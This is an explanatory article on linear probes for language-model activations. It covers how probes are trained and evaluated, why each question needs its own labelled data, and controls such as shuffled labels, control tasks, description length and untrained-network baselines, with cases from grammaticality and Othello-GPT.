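# Linear probes on language model activations: how they answer specific questions and why each new question needs its own labelled dataset

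## How a linear probe is trained and why it answers one question

A linear probe is a small classifier that detects one property from the internal activity of a neural network. For a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, the property might be whether a statement is true or whether a user's request is harmful. As the model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers. The probe multiplies each number in one such list by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Training changes the probe's weights but not the model.

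Probes take little compute to run. On a list of 4,096 numbers, a probe does about 4,096 multiplications, while a model with eight billion parameters does billions for the same word. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, use probes to find out what information a model carries and where. Developers also use them to raise alerts on deployed models. Preparing the training data takes more effort than running the probe. A probe learns from a labelled dataset, a collection of example texts that are each marked with the right answer to one question, and it learns to answer only that question. Someone who has a good probe for truth and wants one for harmful requests has to label a new dataset.

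The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio fitted a linear classifier to every layer of an image-recognition network. They compared these probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. In the image network ResNet-50, the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They also built a deliberately bad network of 128 layers, with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network as a whole learned its task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed half.

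Alain and Bengio needed no extra labels, because they probed for the same image classes that the networks had already learned to predict. But they pointed out that the same method works with any other set of labels, and they wrote the general question with a blank for the factor: "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?" Each new factor needs its own labels.

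### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

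In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It adds to it:

```
r(next layer) = r(this layer) + output of this layer
```

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and writes to it using linear operations. The stream has hundreds of entries per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Some layers also move information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at the last token of a sentence can hold information about the whole sentence.

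Layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, so researchers usually attach probes there. They cannot expect one entry in the stream to represent sentiment and another to represent truth. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. A probe therefore takes a weighted sum of all the entries.

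### From labelled texts to a fitted probe

In a finance paper, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained probes to find sentences about environmental, social and governance matters in company reports and news articles. They used four language models of between 8 and 31 billion parameters.

Training a probe starts with labelled texts. Hazenoot and colleagues used an existing dataset with 2,000 sentences for each of the three topics. Three expert annotators had followed a shared rubric to label each sentence 1 if the topic was present and 0 if not. For each topic, 500 of the sentences came from a keyword search, which can return sentences that aren't about the topic. For example, a sentence containing "green" may be about a traffic light. Such a sentence is a hard negative, an example that resembles the positive class but belongs to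 the negative one. Without hard negatives, a probe could score well by detecting only the keywords.

Next the researcher runs the model over each text and saves the activations at one or more layers. Middle layers often work best. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of six properties, including sycophancy and truthfulness, in which probes did best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. Hazenoot and colleagues avoided choosing a layer by fitting a probe at every layer except the earliest and then training a second small classifier to combine the scores.

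A sentence of thirty tokens yields thirty vectors per layer, and an ordinary probe takes one. Reducing the many to one is pooling. The simplest options are to keep the last token's vector, to average over all the tokens, or to take the largest value of each entry. Hazenoot and colleagues got their best environmental results with the last token and their best social and governance results with the maximum, so the right choice seems to depend on the question. (Some probes learn to give certain tokens more weight than others.)

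Then comes the fit. The most common choice is logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Write h for a pooled activation, w for the list of weights, b for a constant, and w·h for the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … . The probe turns its score into a probability that the answer is yes:

```
p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))
```

With n training examples, and labels y equal to 1 or 0, training looks for the w and b that minimise

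```
−(1/n) Σ [ y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h)) ]  +  λ (w₁² + w₂² + …)
```

The loss is the sum of a cross-entropy term and an L2 penalty. The cross-entropy term is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The penalty grows as the weights get larger, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. The penalty matters because activation vectors are long and datasets are often small. When a vector has more entries than the dataset has examples, some set of weights will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The penalty reduces this risk but does not remove it. The loss has no false minima where the search could get stuck. Alain and Bengio stressed this advantage for their own version, which handles any number of classes and is equivalent to logistic regression when there are two. Hazenoot and colleagues used ridge classification,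 a closely related method that keeps the penalty but replaces cross-entropy with squared error.

The other standard fit needs no search. Let μ₊ be the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ the average of the negative ones. Then

```
w = μ₊ − μ₋        b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2
```

The weights are the difference between the class means, and the constant puts the threshold halfway between those means. This fit ignores how widely the examples in each class vary around their mean. Logistic regression can account for this variation and put less weight on an entry that varies for reasons unrelated to the label.

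Both methods produce a weight vector w, which interpretability researchers call a direction. Moving an activation along w raises the probe's score faster than moving it the same distance in any other direction. The boundary between yes and no is a flat surface perpendicular to w.

The last two steps are to choose a threshold and to test the probe. By default, a logistic probe classifies an example as positive when p is above 0.5. A developer who can tolerate few false alarms would choose a higher threshold using validation examples that were not used to fit the probe, then measure performance on a third set that was used for neither step. Hazenoot and colleagues measured how much this separation matters for concept vectors, a method they compared with probes. Choosing the threshold on the test sentences instead of the validation sentences raised the measured accuracy of concept vectors by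 1.3 percentage points on average and 3.8 in the worst case, although the method itself had not improved. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other choices that affect the results: the penalty, the optimiser, when training stops, how unequal classes are handled and how the data is split.

They cross-validated the probes by training on four fifths of the sentences and testing on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every sentence had been tested. The best probes correctly classified 95.1% of environmental, 92.2% of social and 86.4% of governance sentences. These figures are 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points below those of models that other researchers had retrained for each topic. On a separate test split, the probes also beat the four models' own yes-or-no answers in all twelve pairings of model and topic, by 6.1 points on average.

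### Measuring errors

Accuracy, the share of examples classified correctly, is misleading when one class is rare. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a probe that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Two other rates measure the two kinds of mistake separately. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples, here harmless requests, that the probe flags at a given threshold. The false negative rate is the share of positive examples that it misses. Raising the threshold can lower the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate, but never the reverse.

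A third measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a probe with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes if its threshold is in the wrong place.

### Four sentences, two questions

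Suppose a model's activations have only two entries, so that the example is small enough to work through by hand. The model reads four sentences, one favourable and one unfavourable in each of English and French. The table gives their activations and their scores w·h from three probes, all fitted by difference of means.

| Sentence | Activation | Sentiment probe, w = (2, 1) | Language probe, w = (−1, 3) | Badly trained sentiment probe, w = (3, −2) |
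|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, positive | (4, 1) | 9 | −1 | 10 |
| English, negative | (2, 0) | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| French, positive | (3, 4) | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| French, negative | (1, 3) | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| *Threshold* | | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

For the first question, sentiment, the two positive sentences average (3.5, 2.5) and the two negative ones average (1.5, 1.5), so the direction is the difference, (2, 1). The midpoint between the averages, (2.5, 2), scores 7, which is the threshold. The positive sentences score 9 and 10 and the negative ones score 4 and 5, so the probe sorts all four correctly.

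The same four activations can also be labelled by language. The French average minus the English average is (2, 3.5) − (3, 0.5) = (−1, 3). The midpoint is the same as before but scores 3.5 along the new direction. The French sentences score 9 and 8 and the English ones −1 and −2, so the probe again classifies all four correctly. The model, texts and formula are the same in both fits, and only the change in labels produces a different probe.

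The usual measure of how closely two directions align is their cosine, the weighted sum of one vector with the other divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here it is 1/√50, or about 0.14, so the two directions are nearly perpendicular. If someone uses the sentiment probe to detect French, it flags the two positive sentences, one French and one English, and gets two of four right, which is chance. Its AUROC for language is 0.75, because the directions are not quite perpendicular and each French sentence scores one point above its English counterpart. Four sentences are far too few for that figure to mean much, but the example shows that a probe can rank sentences better than chance even when its thresholded accuracy is at chance.

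The third probe learns the wrong property because its labels fit more than one question. Suppose the sentiment data contains positive sentences only in English and negative ones only in French. The training set is then (4, 1) against (1, 3), the direction is (3, −2), and the threshold is 3.5. The probe classifies both training sentences correctly but gets the other two wrong. The negative English sentence scores 6 and is classified as positive, and the positive French one scores 1 and is classified as negative. Across all four sentences, the probe perfectly detects English instead of sentiment. Language is a confound here, a feature that goes together with the label in the training data without being the property in question. Each label was correct for sentiment, but the labels fitted language equally well, and the fitting procedure has no access to which property the collector had in mind.

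The two English sentences alone would have been enough training data. They form a contrast pair, meaning that they differ, as far as possible, only in the property of interest. They give the direction (2, 1) and a threshold of 6.5, and the resulting probe classifies the French sentences correctly without having been trained on any. It transfers to French because, in this constructed example, going from negative to positive adds exactly (2, 1) to the activation in either language.

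Real models are less obliging. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied the same four-way design with shape and colour in place of sentiment and language. They trained a difference-of-means probe to tell squares from circles using red examples only, and asked how often it would fail on blue ones. Let α be the cosine between the shape direction among red examples and the shape direction among blue ones. If the blue scores follow a bell curve, the error rate is roughly

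```
error ≈ Φ( −α · ‖u‖ / 2σ )
```

where ‖u‖ is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ is the spread of the blue scores, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Say ‖u‖/2σ is 2. With α = 1, as in the four-sentence example, the probe errs on about 2% of blue cases. With α = 0.5 it errs on 16%, and with α = 0 it guesses. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained themselves, α levelled off well below 1. The formula also assumes that the threshold sits at the midpoint of the blue classes, and finding that midpoint normally takes labelled blue examples. So a change of context can call for new labels even when the question, in words, stays the same.

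### What a second question can reuse

The same model can be reused unchanged for a second question, and often the stored activations can be too. Alain and Bengio recommended saving activations to disk. Their ResNet-50 processed about 100 images a second, while they could read saved features at about 6,000 a second, which made repeated passes over the data much faster. The storage is manageable for a language model. The activations for a thousand texts of a hundred tokens, with 4,096 entries per token at two bytes each, take up about 0.8 gigabytes per layer, or 8 megabytes after pooling. Someone who keeps only the pooled vectors saves space but has to run the model again if the next question needs another kind of pooling.

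Reusing activations also requires giving the model the same input. Hazenoot and colleagues put every sentence inside a short prompt that directed the model towards the topic, and they chose the prompt separately for each model and topic. An activation depends on everything the model has read up to that token, so the same sentence produces different activations inside an environmental prompt and a governance prompt. When the researchers tried seven prompts on the governance question, the accuracy of last-token probes varied by 3 to 5 points. Tailoring the prompt to the question can therefore improve accuracy, but it requires running the model again.

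Each new question needs new labels, even when the texts stay the same. In the dataset that Hazenoot and colleagues used, the three topics share 1,000 sentences, and annotators had to label each sentence once per topic, because knowing that a sentence is about pollution does not settle whether it is also about how a board of directors works. With the new labels, researchers must refit the weights, reset the threshold and test the finished probe again, since its error rates on one question can't be inferred from those on another. Sometimes they also need new texts. A probe for harmful requests needs many examples of them, and a collection of company reports contains few or none.

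The new dataset need not be large. With 100 labelled sentences, the probes of Hazenoot and colleagues matched the model's own answers in eight of the twelve pairings, and with 250 they did so in eleven. One annotator could label that many in an afternoon, at least for topics as easy to recognise as these. Choosing the examples may be harder than labelling them. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difficulty with a probe for cats, where the researchers who collected the examples will not have thought of every context, and the model might represent cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as a metaphor along different directions.

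Researchers normally train one probe per concept, as *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) observes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) is typical in using a separate labelled dataset for each of toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, all probed in the same residual stream. Its "reasoning" dataset contrasts questions that require combining several facts with questions that require recalling one, and the two classes come from different sources. This definition of reasoning is sensible but narrow, and any difference in style between the sources could be a confound, as language was above. Readers therefore have to look at the examples to know what a "reasoning" probe detects.

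### Why a weighted sum is enough

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual justification for expecting a simple weighted sum to work on a deep, highly nonlinear network. Lee and colleagues trace its popular form to a 2022 paper from Anthropic: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature has such a direction, from a weak version, in which some do.

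The strong version appears to be false. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction runs through the week in order. A straight cut can still separate Monday from the other six days, so a yes-or-no probe for Monday may still work. The weak version is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a feature that fails was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose a claim about one feature at a time, for a given model, place in the model and dataset. The feature is linearly represented there if some set of weights and constants keeps the average error below a stated tolerance. This definition is close to a description of training a probe and checking whether it works, and meeting it for one feature does not guarantee that another feature will meet it.

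Two datasets with the same name may also concern different features. One study in the survey treats gender as the difference between words such as "king" and "queen", while another looks at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Finding a linear direction for the first feature is not evidence that one exists for the second. Lee and colleagues also distinguish between whether a feature is decodable and whether the model uses it, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) likewise warns that a decodable feature is not necessarily one the model uses.

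In the simplest mathematical form of the hypothesis, an activation is the sum of one vector per concept. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that a plain sum loses order, so the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would get the same activation, as would "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". They propose that the model combines each item with its role, such as actor with subject and chef with object, then adds up the combinations. A linear operation can still read out the item in a given role, so linear probes still work. Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences built from one fixed template, where their construction captured over 60% of the variance in large language models and over 90% in models specialised for sentence embeddings. They still needed separate probes for the subject, the verb and the object.

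Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, explain linear readout by the transformer's architecture, whose parts pass information to each other through linear operations. Attention applies a linear map to the information it moves between tokens, and the final step from activation to next-token scores is also linear. If a feature has to pass through one of these operations, the model must store it in a form that a linear map can pick up across contexts. A probe can read the feature too because it is also a linear map.

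Their theorem is limited because it assumes that a linear interface can recover the feature. It doesn't establish which features meet that condition, and they acknowledge that features which work through nonlinear parts of attention may not. Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular division, with a small nonlinear network in place of the linear output step. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on its activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the model arranged numbers in the circular pattern known from ordinary transformers, and the probe succeeded. This fits the idea that linear outputs push a model towards linearly readable features, though the evidence comes from one tiny model on one task.

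Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove in *All or None* that, under certain conditions, if two models assign the same probabilities to every next token, certain linear properties hold in both or in neither. One of their examples is a probe for "Is the text written in English?" Even when a property holds in both, the models can use different coordinates, so a probe's weights from one would not generally work in the other. Separately developed models also rarely assign the same probabilities to every next token.

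Saurez and colleagues also conclude that the activation of a class's own name should point in the direction of the class, which would save a good deal of labelling if it held widely. To find mentions of France, one would run the model on the word "France" and use the resulting activation as the probe. On Llama 3 8B, this method gave 84% accuracy in sorting descriptions into six classes of animal, but only 52% for six emotions, where guessing would give 17%. Both figures are for the best attention head, one of the many parallel units that make up attention, and picking the best head also requires labelled examples.

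## Grammar in sentences: what a probe's accuracy shows

For some questions, a program can produce the labels. Scrambling a grammatical sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, so a program can build a labelled dataset for grammar from ordinary sentences, without hired annotators. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, did this to find out whether language models distinguish grammatical sentences from likely ones. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks a rule of English, but people often make this mistake, while many correct sentences with unusual meanings almost never occur. Language models learn to give likely text a high probability, so the probability they give a sentence depends on its grammar and on everything else that makes it common.

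### The grammaticality probe

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and Project Gutenberg books and labelled them grammatical. They made a damaged copy of each sentence by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five words or shuffling five neighbouring words, and labelled the copies ungrammatical. Some of these labels are wrong, because a sentence can still be grammatical after losing a word. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 check 5,000 sentences of each kind, and it judged about 94% of the originals and 6% of the damaged copies to be grammatical.

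The probe was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, fitted to the activation at the last token, which is usually a punctuation mark. The researchers fitted it on 80% of the data and used the other 20% to choose the layer and the penalty. Middle layers generally did best. They repeated this for six base models (models without the later training that makes them assistants), two each from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with one to nine billion parameters.

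The test sets were three English benchmarks whose kinds of sentences and errors differed from those in the training data. The main baseline was the model's log-probability for each sentence, averaged over its tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was about 0.76 on BLiMP, 0.82 on CoLA and 0.64 on SyntaxGym, against 0.61, 0.69 and 0.53 for log-probability. BLiMP consists of pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". When the task was only to pick the better sentence of each pair, the gap narrowed, with the probe choosing correctly roughly 84% of the time and log-probability 78%. This is probably because the two sentences share most of their words and meaning, so most differences in likelihood that have nothing to do with grammar cancel out. The probe also did much better on some rules than on others, with a BLiMP AUROC of 0.94 for agreement between determiners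 and nouns but 0.64 for quantifiers.

Likelihood is a confound, since a scrambled sentence is improbable as well as ungrammatical. Wang and colleagues tested for this with pairs of grammatical sentences in which only one is plausible, such as an actor winning an award and an actor winning a battle. The probe was worse than log-probability at picking the plausible sentence, as expected if it detects grammar. Its scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with log-probability (coefficients between 0.09 and 0.47). The activations do contain information about likelihood. A separate regression predicted log-probability from the same kind of last-token activation with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.51 to 0.68, depending on the model. This regression needed its own targets, which were log-probabilities the model had already computed.

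The English probes transferred to other languages with mixed results. The researchers tested the probes for the four Llama and Gemma models on Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. The probe had a higher AUROC than log-probability in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The Gemma 2 9B probe reached 0.83 in Swedish and 0.65 in Russian, but the Llama 3.2 1B probe did not exceed 0.59 in any language except Swedish. On Dutch sentence pairs, log-probability picked the grammatical sentence more often than the probe did for all four models.

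Probes trained on the non-English benchmarks transferred worse, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.60 when tested on one another's languages in Llama 3.2 1B. Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates the models' representations. But the English probe was trained on damaged sentences and the others on benchmark sentences, which could also explain part of the difference.

### Why training accuracy proves nothing

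These are all scores on sentences that the probe did not see in training. As noted earlier, a probe can fit its training sentences perfectly even if the labels are random. To see why, write each label as +1 or −1 and look for weights w and a constant b that reproduce every label exactly:

```
w·h₁ + b = y₁
w·h₂ + b = y₂
   ...
```

A linear probe on activations with d entries has d weights and one constant, so there are d + 1 unknowns. Fitting it to d + 1 examples gives d + 1 equations. If the points are in general position (in a plane, this means that no three lie on one line), these equations have a solution for every choice of labels. A probe on activations with 4,096 entries can therefore fit 4,097 texts perfectly, even with labels chosen by coin toss.

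In d dimensions, any set of d + 2 points has at least one labelling that no flat boundary can separate. In a plane, a straight line can separate the corners of a triangle under all eight labellings, but the corners of a square under only 14 of 16. It fails on the two labellings where opposite corners match and adjacent corners differ. Such failures are rare at first as points are added. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can still fit half of all possible labellings of 8,194 points.

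If a probe fits all 100 sentences it was trained on, that is not evidence about the model. Wang and colleagues had close to 80,000 training sentences and at most 4,096 entries per activation, so their probes could not have fitted random labels perfectly. But a probe can still partly fit random labels, which would make its accuracy higher on the training sentences than on new ones.

### Held-out data, shuffled labels and untrained models

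The basic remedy for memorisation is to test the probe on held-out examples. A probe that has memorised coin-toss labels will be right about half the time on new texts. If a probe does much better than chance on a large enough held-out set, the labels must follow some pattern that also holds beyond the training examples.

Researchers can check whether a probe's score comes from luck or a mistake by shuffling the labels. They assign the training labels to the training texts at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and penalty. They then test the probe on held-out texts with their true labels. Many such runs show the range of scores that chance produces. This is most useful with small datasets, where the best of thirty layers can score well by chance. If the shuffled probes consistently score above chance, information has probably leaked from the test set into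 training.

Shuffling the labels does not reveal confounds. A probe that succeeds only by detecting the word "not" would still fail after shuffling, because shuffling also breaks the link between that word and the label.

Comparing the model with an untrained one helps with this problem. The researcher builds a network with the same architecture but random weights and trains the same kind of probe on its activations. These activations still depend on the input, so the probe can use whatever information the words themselves carry. If the probe does better on the trained model, the difference comes from what that model learned. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that even random features carry significant information that a probe can decode.

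Wang and colleagues do not report an untrained-model control, so it is unclear how much of their probes' accuracy depends on the language model's training. A probe on an untrained network would probably do better on the damaged sentences, where a random word may look out of place, than on BLiMP pairs that differ in one pronoun. None of these controls tests whether a model uses the information a probe finds. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that early layers held decodable information that later computation bypassed.

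### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers developed many of these controls before the current generation of language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, using part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They were concerned that a probe could learn that "walk" is usually a verb just by recognising the word, even if the activation held no information about its grammatical role. Testing on held-out sentences does not rule this out, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

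Their solution was to measure how well a probe can memorise words. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, roughly in proportion to how often each tag occurs. They then relabelled every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the context. Finally, they trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels and tested it on held-out sentences. Knowledge of grammar is no help in this control task. The probe can succeed only by identifying each word and recalling its arbitrary tag. They defined selectivity as a difference in accuracy:

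```
selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels
```

The table compares a linear probe with one that has a hidden layer, which lets it learn curved boundaries. The untrained network takes ELMo's word vectors as input and combines them using random weights. Selectivity is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Activations | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | Hidden layer: real | Hidden layer: control | Hidden layer: selectivity |
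|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On the first layer of ELMo, the two probes are equally good at the real task, but the probe with a hidden layer is almost as good at predicting random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe is more selective, which is one reason to prefer linear probes, but it still gets 71.2% on random tags. It has about 46,000 weights (45 tags times 1,024 entries per activation), which it can use to memorise them. When Hewitt and Liang restricted its weight matrix to rank 10, accuracy on random tags fell to 64.0%, while accuracy on the real task stayed at 97.0%.

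Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. Selectivity also suggests that layer 2 learned something about parts of speech, which might not be clear from accuracy alone. A probe on layer 2 is only 0.3 points more accurate than one on the untrained network, but about 11 points more selective.

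*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not look like natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always gets the same tag in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based method that reached 74% on the control labels, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe alone. But an activation that makes word identity easy to read already contains most of the information the control task needs.

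Control tasks are still used for questions about individual words, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but they are harder to apply to a grammaticality probe. Belinkov points out that they measure memorisation of words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. Unlike words, most sentences occur only once in a dataset, so giving each distinct sentence a fixed random label would be almost the same as shuffling the labels. Memorising those labels would not help the probe on held-out sentences.

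### How many labels a property takes to learn

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for this. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a dataset, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the shorter her message can be.

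In the online version of the measure, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels without any help from a probe, at a cost of log₂K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels. Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. This continues until Bob has all the labels. A label to which the current probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The total is

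```
L = t₁ log₂K  −  Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)
```

where the sum runs over the blocks after the first, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose a yes-or-no property has 800 labels, sent in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first 100 labels take 100 bits. If the property is easy, the probe might give every correct answer a probability of 0.95 after those 100 labels. The other 700 labels then take about 0.07 bits each, for a total of 152 bits. For a harder property, the probability might still be 0.5 after 100 labels, rise to 0.6 after 200 and reach 0.95 only after 400. The total is then 377 bits. Both probes are equally good by the end, but the code for the second property is more than twice as long because the probe needed more labels to learn it.

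Voita and Titov applied the measure to ELMo, using part-of-speech tags and Hewitt and Liang's random control labels. Their probe had two hidden layers, a type with low selectivity. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, accuracy was 93.7% for the real tags and 96.3% for the control labels, so the control labels seemed better represented when judged by accuracy. But the code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. On the next layer the gap was larger, at 96 kilobits against 515. The measure also distinguished trained from untrained networks. In another part-of-speech experiment, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, but the untrained network's code was about 50% longer.

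Changing the size of the probe or the random seed could reverse comparisons based on accuracy, while those based on code length stayed stable. Code length is also a better guide than final accuracy to how much labelling a new question will need. A few hundred labels may be enough to learn a property with a short code.

### Reading properties from a random network

In October 2026, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, raised a problem that held-out data cannot solve. Suppose that every entry of an activation is a random function of the input, and that nobody has trained the network. With enough such functions, some weighted sum of them will come close to almost any smooth quantity. For k quantities and d random features, the expected squared error is at most

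```
k K² R² / d
```

where K is a limit on the size of each feature, and R is larger for quantities that are harder to build from those features. Doubling the number of features halves this limit. The weighted sum works across all inputs from the same source, including new ones, so this is a different problem from memorising a training set. A wide enough network can pass a held-out test even though it has learned nothing.

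They tested the argument in a simulation with two hidden numbers, drawn at random from a square. A fixed random transformation turned each pair into 256 values, which went into a small nonlinear network. When the network had random weights and a width of about 100, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. The probe did as well on this untrained network as on one trained to report the numbers.

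Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests to tell the two networks apart. One of them, reverse predictivity, predicts the activations from the hidden numbers and measures how much of the activations' variation this explains (R²). At a width of 1,024, the R² was 0.99 for a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 0.78 for one trained without it and about 0.2 for the untrained network. A probe could decode the hidden numbers almost perfectly from all three networks.

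Spectral concentration measures how far the hidden numbers account for the directions along which the activations vary most. It separated the trained and untrained networks clearly at small widths but less well at 1,024, where the untrained network scored 0.71 and the trained one 1.00. In the last test, the researchers fitted the probe under one condition and tested it under another. In the simulation, they fitted it on points near the centre of the square and tested it on points further out, and the untrained network did almost as well as the trained one at large widths.

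Their experiments on real models use vision models, and they leave language models to future work. They probed DINOv3, an image model, for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained copy. The untrained copy's score rose to 0.66 when they tuned the probe's penalty instead of fixing it in advance, so a badly fitted probe can make an untrained-model control look weak. In the reverse direction, R² was only 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. When they tested a probe on a different drawing style from the one it was trained on, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

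It is unclear how far the random-features argument applies to grammar. The hidden numbers in the simulation vary smoothly, but changing a single word can make a sentence ungrammatical. Grammaticality would presumably need far more than 100 random features, and the theorem does not show whether 4,096 would be enough. Probing an untrained copy of Llama would test this directly.

A low score on reverse predictivity would not make a grammaticality probe useless either. A sentence's activation carries many properties, so grammaticality can account for only a small part of the variation. Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration test whether the probed properties dominate the representation, but a detector can work even if they don't. It does need to work on data unlike its training set, which is also hard for probes of truth. The grammaticality probes have partly managed this, with better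 results on the English benchmarks than in most of the other languages.

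## The board in Othello: how the choice of labels changes the result

A program that follows the rules of a board game can compute the position after every move, so it can label any number of examples without error. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello to test whether a model trained only on lists of moves keeps track of the board.

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and black goes first. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change squares far from where it was played, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

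Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Each game was a sequence of square names, such as C5 and E6, with no board, rules or colours. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To check that the model had not memorised games, the researchers trained a second model without any games that open with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

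### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues labelled every square black, white or empty and trained probes to recover these labels from the activations. The best linear probes were wrong on 20.4% of squares. This is better than always answering "empty", which is wrong on 47%, but not much better than linear probes on an untrained network, which were wrong on 26.7%. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares for the trained model, compared with 25.4% for the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but in a form that was "nonlinear in an essential way".

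Nanda suspected that there was a simpler explanation. His blog post *Actually Othello GPT Has a Linear Emergent World* (2023) describes how he started by looking at individual neurons and noticed that some fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and the reverse colours on even moves. This makes sense if the neuron responds to whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and the rules are the same for both once the colours are swapped.

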